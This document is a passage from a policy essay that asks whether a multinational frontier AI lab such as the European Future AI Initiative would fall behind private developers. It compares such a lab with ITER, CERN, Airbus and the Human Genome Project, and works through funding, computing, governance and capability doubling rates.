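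Descriptions of the lab's purpose vary. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint lab for frontier models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) mentions it as a way to foster start-ups, separately from the projects that Airbus, Mistral, Siemens and five other companies pledged at the same summit. The founders emphasize research "beyond" large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, lists models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action, new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery.

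EFAI therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. It is meant to find new methods, and its founders have not promised a model to rival the leading ones, so training only modest models would not by itself mean it had failed.

**Money.** The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. Part of this is computing time and engineering help, according to *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish news report in Super Express. Libnanews notes that the founders have not said how much cash the lab will receive. Even if the whole billion were cash, EFAI would have about a fiftieth of the annual budget that the Centre for Future Generations proposed.

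**Computing.** The seven governments plan to provide 100 million hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running around the clock. That is twice the size of Domyn's cluster but fewer than the 13,800 Nvidia chips that AI Central reports for Mistral's new data centre near Paris. The public share is also less firm than the private one. The Élysée says participating countries are "planning" the hours, and Libnanews says they are still studying the idea.

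If these 500 million hours make up the rest of the first billion, the founders are valuing them at around €0.40 each, far below commercial cloud prices. More probably, they left some or all of the public computing out of the total. Either way, adding up the published figures would not give a reliable budget.

**Decision rules.** The states are setting up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for digital projects run by at least three member states, so they do not need to negotiate a new treaty. An EDIC has a director and an assembly of its members, and its statutes set the members' voting rights. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities funded by centrally managed EU programmes. EFAI's founders are still preparing its consortium, so it is not yet known whether one government will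 be able to block a decision.

The consortium will pool the public computing and own the lab, a separate non-profit European company. Libnanews reports that the lab itself will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing between them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the lab's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources.

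The founders plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027. That is fast for a lab that does not yet have a director or its two legal entities, especially since each country has its own procedure for joining. The Commission has promised to speed up its part of the approval.

### Which of ITER's features the new bodies copy

| Feature | ITER | EFAI | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
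| Who is in charge | Seven members under a treaty | A lab owned by a consortium of states | A consortium led by one company |
| What governments contribute | Mostly finished components | Computing time | Computing time |
| Shares by country | Fixed: five elevenths for Europe, one eleventh for each other member | Not yet announced | None |
| Who divides the work | Governments, before construction began | The lab's management | The winning consortium |

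EFAI copies ITER's use of in-kind contributions, but computing time is much easier to replace than a section of a vacuum vessel. If Italy's machines are busy, a small experiment can often run in Finland, whereas ITER can't use a Japanese magnet in place of a missing European vessel sector.

But the hours are not fully interchangeable. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them, so 11,400 chips' worth of time spread across several countries is less useful than a single cluster of that size. Engineers also have to adapt and test their software for different hardware, since Finland's LUMI supercomputer uses AMD chips and Germany's JUPITER uses Nvidia's. Libnanews points out that the founders have not named the sites or said how they will split the hours. If each government offers whatever time it has spare on its own machine, EFAI could end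 up with a mild version of ITER's problem, in which the centre is responsible for the result but does not control the supply.

EFAI differs from ITER mainly in that its managers will decide who does the work. They should be able to drop a failing project and give its computing to another team without asking the governments involved. But the states will own the lab, and a government that supplies a large share of the computing hours may expect research jobs or projects in return. The founders could limit this by writing hiring and allocation rules into the statutes before the first disagreement.

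ITER is ahead of EFAI on sharing results because its treaty already has licensing rules. EFAI's founders want both open science and new companies, and these aims can conflict once a result has commercial value. Libnanews reports that they have not settled the licences for results, models or model parameters. Private partners are supplying most of the money pledged so far, so they will have a strong bargaining position when the founders write those terms.

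## Whether a multinational AI lab would fall behind

The argument from ITER ends by claiming that a multinational AI lab would be in the same position as the reactor. The claim is most plausible for a lab that trains its own leading models, and even then it needs four premises:

1. **Shared governance costs time.** Several governments take longer than one company to found a lab, choose its sites, hire its staff and buy its equipment.
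2. **Lost time costs more in AI than in fusion.** The best models improve so fast that a year's delay leaves a lab far behind.
3. **Rivals keep running.** Private companies and single states don't wait for the lab to catch up.
4. **The lab's purpose is to be at the frontier.** If it exists for some other reason, it can trail without failing.

The conclusion fails if any one of them is false.

### Whether sharing control would slow the lab down

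An AI lab could avoid most of the causes of ITER's delays. ITER's members are building one machine from parts made in many factories, and a misshapen part can delay all the work that follows. An AI lab mainly needs a data centre full of identical chips, which it can buy ready-made. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that this equipment is modular, so a lab could expand its computing much faster than past science megaprojects grew. If one delivery is late, researchers can use the chips they already have.

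The founders of a multinational AI lab can also choose lighter rules than ITER's. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends fewer main sites than member states, and appointed managers who run the lab with little interference from governments. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) will use an existing EU legal form instead of a new treaty, and its founders want it working about six months after launch.

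The EU's AI gigafactories, which are simpler than a multinational lab, are already late. The EU announced the plan in February 2025, and officials at one point expected to choose the winners by the end of that year. They opened the tender in July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. Nobody had bid by late October, and the organisers moved the deadline to 3 December (Infobae, *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías*, 2026). They later extended it to 30 December for the largest sites (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*) and to 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026).

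Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told ECO and other reporters that member states had asked for the extra time to arrange financing and contracts. She hopes the projects can start within a year. If the winners sign in late 2027 and take the permitted 18 months to build, the sites would open in 2029. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected them to open in 2027. In July 2026, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave the date as mid-2028.

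Shared control explains only some of this delay. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting, says bidders doubt that enough companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. A single government would have the same problem. Bidders also worry about public money, because only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available now. That problem does come from sharing control, since the rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament are still negotiating.

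Countries are also competing over sites again. Virkkunen said the Commission had expected four or five participants in the gigafactory scheme but received 77 proposals for 60 locations. Spain's digital minister repeated, five weeks before a general election, that his country would host one of the first gigafactories. The EU can satisfy several countries because it has seven sites to award, but a dispute over the location of a single lab's headquarters could be harder to settle, as it was for ITER and JET.

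In the Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues also suggest that members could contribute in kind, as ITER's do, and receive licensing rights in proportion to what they put in. A government that measures its contribution will probably also measure the jobs and contracts it gets back.

Hiring may also be slow. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. They include anyone who comes from such a country, even if they now work for an American company, so the 87 are potential recruits who may not be available. They propose "substantial salaries", which public pay scales rarely allow.

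The first premise is therefore probably true, but the delay should be shorter than ITER's. Given the gigafactories' record, a reasonable guess is that a large project would lose one or two years before the lab opens. EFAI could lose less time because it is small and its founders have not tried to build a data centre for it.

### What a year of delay costs

A fusion record can last for decades, while the lead in AI can change within weeks. JET's Q of 0.67, the highest in any tokamak, has stood since 1997. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with 53 points each, in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

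Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. Its September 2026 analysis found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. A lab one year behind Astra would therefore have a model only slightly better than GPT-5.

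METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the longest horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

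If progress continues at a steady rate, a lab's lag determines how its task length compares with the leader's:

lab's task length ÷ leader's task length = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of the tasks AI models can handle doubles every four months, a lab twelve months behind has missed three doublings, so its models handle tasks one-eighth as long as the leader's. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours or more. If the leader's models can handle 16-hour tasks, the lab's can handle two-hour tasks.

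The table gives the lab's task length as a share of the leader's. The last column is a hypothetical slowdown.

| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 59% | 74% | 84% |
| 6 months | 25% | 35% | 55% | 71% |
| 12 months | 6% | 12.5% | 30% | 50% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9% | 25% |

The lower rows are rough because they assume that the trend continues. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can be sure that the doubling has kept its pace since spring. Task length also isn't the same as usefulness, since a model that can do two-hour tasks is enough for many businesses, and the value of moving to 16 hours depends on the work.

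If the lab's lag stays constant, the ratio between the task lengths the leader and the lab can handle stays the same, but the gap in hours grows. In the four-month example, a year later the leader would handle 128-hour tasks and the lab 16-hour ones, widening the gap from 14 hours to 112. The wider gap matters most to someone who needs the best system available, such as a government defending its networks against an attacker who has it.

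ITER's target of a Q of 10 is the same in 2044 as it was in 2001, so a delay makes the machine more expensive but doesn't make the target harder to reach. For an AI lab, the cost of reaching the frontier also rises during a delay. Using Epoch AI's data, Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. If governments agreed in 2026 on a budget that covered one leading run, and the lab took two years to open, the money would pay for about a sixth of a leading run in 2028. The projection assumes that past growth continues, and Epoch AI cautions that estimates of this kind are unreliable, but a lab with a fixed multi-year budget would fall behind at any similar growth rate.

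The strongest objection to the second premise is that a late lab can make up some of the delay. A lab that opens in 2029 can buy newer chips, read the published research and copy proven methods instead of repeating the work of 2027. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the leading models while spending less. A two-year delay in opening might leave a lab's models only six or twelve months behind once it is running well.

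That reply helps less than it seems to, because DeepSeek, Mistral and other labs already follow the leaders and release open models that anyone can download and run. Late in 2025, Abecassis and colleagues cited an estimate that some open models trailed the best closed ones by only three months in certain capabilities, though elsewhere they put the lag at more than six. The gap was still large in September 2026, when Xiaomi claimed 46 points for its best open model on the Artificial Analysis ranking, against 58 for the leader, though points don't translate directly into months. A multinational lab that settled twelve months behind would probably have spent billions on a model worse than one its members could download for free.

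Abecassis and colleagues answer that open models may not stay available. Some licences forbid military use, and governments may stop companies from releasing models that could help build a weapon. They also expect the gap to widen if AI systems do more of the research behind the next generation. If these forecasts are right, a jointly owned model would be worth having even if it trailed.

### Whether rivals would keep running

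Nobody could overtake a lab that included all its potential rivals, and Brundage proposes something close to this in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A small group of companies and countries would first work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research, and only then build more capable systems. As more members joined, the project would become the leader in advanced AI. He argues that companies at similar levels of capability can't risk slowing down for safety, whereas a single project far ahead of everyone else could take its time. In his version, being slow would be an advantage for the lab, provided its members had stopped racing one another.

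Brundage himself rates the idea as far from ready, because nobody has a detailed plan that gives companies and governments a reason to join. ITER is also a discouraging precedent. It has the members one would want, including the United States, China, the European Union and Russia, but its rivals come from those countries too. China is building BEST while it makes parts for ITER, CFS is an American company, and the EU plans fusion facilities of its own. Joining ITER didn't commit any of them to stop competing with it, and an AI treaty would have to explicitly forbid members from competing with the joint lab.

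Members might also leave. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay on what a coalition of middle powers would need to reach the frontier, expects the United States to try to break up such a coalition. The United States could, for example, offer Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls to stay out. He proposes that members commit most of their money, people and infrastructure in advance, so that leaving would be expensive. ITER's treaty also makes leaving expensive, and all seven members have stayed, but governments take longer to sign an agreement they can't easily leave.

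Companies and states could also agree to slow down without merging. At the India AI Impact Summit, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each called for some form of international oversight of AI. Oversight alone wouldn't limit the pace of development, but a binding limit would make being behind matter much less. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every twelve months instead of every four, a lab a year behind would handle tasks half as long as the leader's instead of an eighth as long. If the agreement capped capability, a lab a year behind would reach the cap a year after the leader and then be level.

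A slowdown would therefore help a multinational lab more than almost any improvement in its governance. But the lab could not bring one about by itself, because a slowdown would require agreement between the American and Chinese governments and some way to check that nobody was secretly training a more capable model. With both in place, some governments would no longer see a reason to build the lab, since their main motive was the race.

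### Labs that do not have to lead

The argument doesn't directly apply to a lab that studies the safety of other people's models, because such a lab would be useful even if it never trained a leading model. Chatham House says it could produce things such as tests of how robust a model is, tools for auditing companies and datasets for finding harmful biases. Profit-driven companies have little reason to provide enough of these.

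A multinational AI lab would still have a version of the problem, because it would need to study current models, which companies control. Leading developers have promised outside researchers some access, but those promises are voluntary. Chatham House warns that companies will want to keep their training data and engineering methods private, that their safety findings may reach the public late, and that good researchers may not want to work where they can't see the most capable systems.

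If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, a safety lab that got access to models a year late would be studying systems that handle tasks an eighth as long as current ones do. It could miss dangers that appear only in longer tasks, such as a model carrying out an elaborate attack over several days. Research on how models work internally would be affected less, because it may not require the latest model, as Chatham House notes. A legal right to test companies' models therefore probably matters more to a safety lab than the speed of its own procurement.

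A multinational lab could also aim for reliability. Abecassis and colleagues argue that hospitals, banks and governments need models they can control and trust before they use them widely, and that companies racing for capability neglect this market. A lab could lead in reliability while trailing in general capability. But reliability partly depends on capability, since a model that fails at a task isn't reliable at it. Customers may also prefer a stronger model that is wrong less often, whoever built it. The case for such a lab is promising but untested.

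The same document shows how hard it is to give up the fourth premise completely. Abecassis and colleagues say that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful, and that it would bring benefits such as better datasets and trained engineers even if it never reached the frontier. But they also say that only models competitive with the best would free the members from depending on foreign ones. So a lab that trailed could still be a good investment, but by their own account it would not achieve the independence they want it for.

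EFAI's founders want to work on methods beyond large language models, where there is no frontier to compare EFAI with, so no one can say yet whether it is behind. Six months before EFAI's launch, Leicht dismissed European subsidies for long-term research because he expected the results to arrive after American companies had deployed superintelligence. If he is right about the timing, working on different methods doesn't solve the problem of speed.

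### Money and know-how

Two differences between fusion and AI make a competing lab's position worse than ITER's.

ITER has more money than private fusion companies, but a multinational AI lab would have far less than the largest technology companies. Press reports put ITER's cost at around €20 billion, while CFS has raised about $4 billion and all the world's fusion companies together about $13 billion. In AI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The Centre for Future Generations' lab, the most expensive of the European proposals, would need €30 to €35 billion over three years, which the four companies were on course to spend in about three weeks. Their data centres also serve cloud customers, advertisers and shoppers, so the comparison overstates what they spend on training models, but not by enough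 to close the gap.

IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports an open letter by 59 European founders and scientists, who wrote that "we cannot win a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets". Many of the signatories run companies that would benefit from a larger budget. The EU's largest AI programme, the gigafactories, is supposed to attract about €20 billion of private money and €10 billion of public money. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that most of this money isn't guaranteed.

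The second difference is the direction in which know-how moves. In fusion, it went from public laboratories to companies such as CFS. In AI, it would have to go from companies to the multinational lab. Abecassis and colleagues observe that the leading developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents, because a patent would reveal the method. A new lab could read the research papers but not the engineering details that make a very large training run work.

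Money alone doesn't buy that knowledge quickly. Abecassis and colleagues say that Meta had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Leicht says that Elon Musk's xAI has been renting out computing power to Anthropic, a competitor. If rich companies with a single owner find it this hard to reach the frontier, governance can't be the main obstacle. A multinational lab with perfect voting rules might still fall behind for the same reasons as Meta.

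AI has a large advantage over fusion because its mistakes are easier to recover from. A failed training run wastes money and perhaps a few months, whereas defective parts stopped ITER's module assembly for two years. An AI lab also trains many models in succession, so its staff can learn from each one, as ITER's crews did from each module they assembled. A lab that started badly could recover within a couple of years if its members kept funding it.

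A multinational AI lab could fill a data centre with ready-made chips in months, but it would still depend on the US government's permission, because almost all the chips are American. Infobae reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactories' builders get hardware. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. ITER has to wait for its members' factories, but no outsider can stop it from buying magnets.

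### Three views of a lab that trails

Supporters and critics of a multinational AI lab often agree that it would start behind, but they disagree about how far behind and whether that is a reason not to build it.

Sceptics in the AI safety community expect a new lab to be two or three generations of models behind the leaders unless everyone else pauses. If a generation lasts four months, the lab would be eight to twelve months behind, and its models would handle tasks a quarter to an eighth as long as the leaders' models can. If a generation lasts a year, the lab would be two to three years behind, with little hope of catching up. The sceptics would rather governments agreed on binding limits and a body to check that companies respect them.

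Airbus had decades to catch up with Boeing because airlines keep buying the same type of aircraft for that long. Advocates who cite Airbus think a multinational AI lab could also recover from a late start, but AI changes much faster. If the lab took even three years to catch up, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would have doubled nine times, at the four-month doubling rate. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that any precedent would need significant adaptation to match the pace of AI.

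A third group argues that dependence on American models is dangerous enough to justify a multinational lab whatever it costs. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, which Leicht describes as the leading model at the time. He writes that officials were thinking of domestic cybersecurity and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen made a broader point in December, saying that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

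Leicht, who calls himself a sceptic, argues that a reasonable country needs its own frontier AI if the technology gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States can't be relied on to share it. He thinks the evidence for both conditions is growing, but that the cost would be enormous. He says readers who find that cost absurd can take his essay as proof that the plan can't work. The coalition he considers realistic at short notice is the EU, Canada and Australia. Without Britain, Japan and South Korea, it would lack some of the best talent and chip makers.

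| Position | Where the lab ends up | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics of a catch-up lab | Two or three generations behind | Agree on binding limits and inspections |
| Abecassis and colleagues | At or near the frontier, if members pool chips, researchers and data | Build it soon, before the cost rises further |
| Leicht | Near the frontier only with a wartime level of commitment | Build it if frontier AI proves decisive and American access proves unreliable |

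The dependence argument suffers least from a lag. A model that no foreign government can switch off is useful insurance even if it is a year behind. But a downloaded open model offers much of the same insurance, because its developer can't take it back. The argument for a lab therefore depends heavily on whether companies keep releasing good open models, and nobody can promise that they will.

### Choosing ITER, CERN or Airbus as the precedent

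Starting from ITER makes the first premise almost automatic, because ITER is a consortium building a single, unprecedented machine from parts supplied by its members. No private company wanted to compete with CERN, so starting from CERN leaves out the third premise. Abecassis and colleagues allow a fairer comparison by listing both alongside Airbus, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA.

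| Precedent | Effect of sharing control on speed | Did the target move? | Did rivals keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Years to agree, then probably a few more in construction | No | Yes, in members' own countries |
| CERN | About four and a half years to agree | Slowly | National laboratories, but no companies |
| Airbus | About 30 years to become a single company | Slowly | Yes, Boeing |
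| Human Genome Project | Small enough for the project to speed up when a rival appeared | No | Yes, the American company Celera |

The Human Genome Project is a better comparison for a race against companies than the more famous examples. Celera set out in 1998 to finish first, and the public project brought its schedule forward. The two announced their drafts together in June 2000. The work could be divided among laboratories and recombined, as parts of AI research can. The public project published its data as it went, which also helped Celera. But the human genome stayed the same while both sides worked on it, whereas the best AI systems keep improving.

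None of the four precedents had to keep up with a field that changes as fast as AI. The choice of precedent can therefore influence a reader's view of the first and third premises, but it can't settle the second, because the only good evidence on that comes from AI itself.

CERN is supporters' favorite precedent for a multinational AI lab. Seifert, who wants a CERN for AI, counts almost four and a half years from the first public proposal in December 1949 to the last ratification, and he calls CERN's founding an outlier in diplomatic success. At a doubling time of four months, the AI frontier would double more than thirteen times in that period. Governments that want a lab to compete would have to found it several times faster than CERN was founded.
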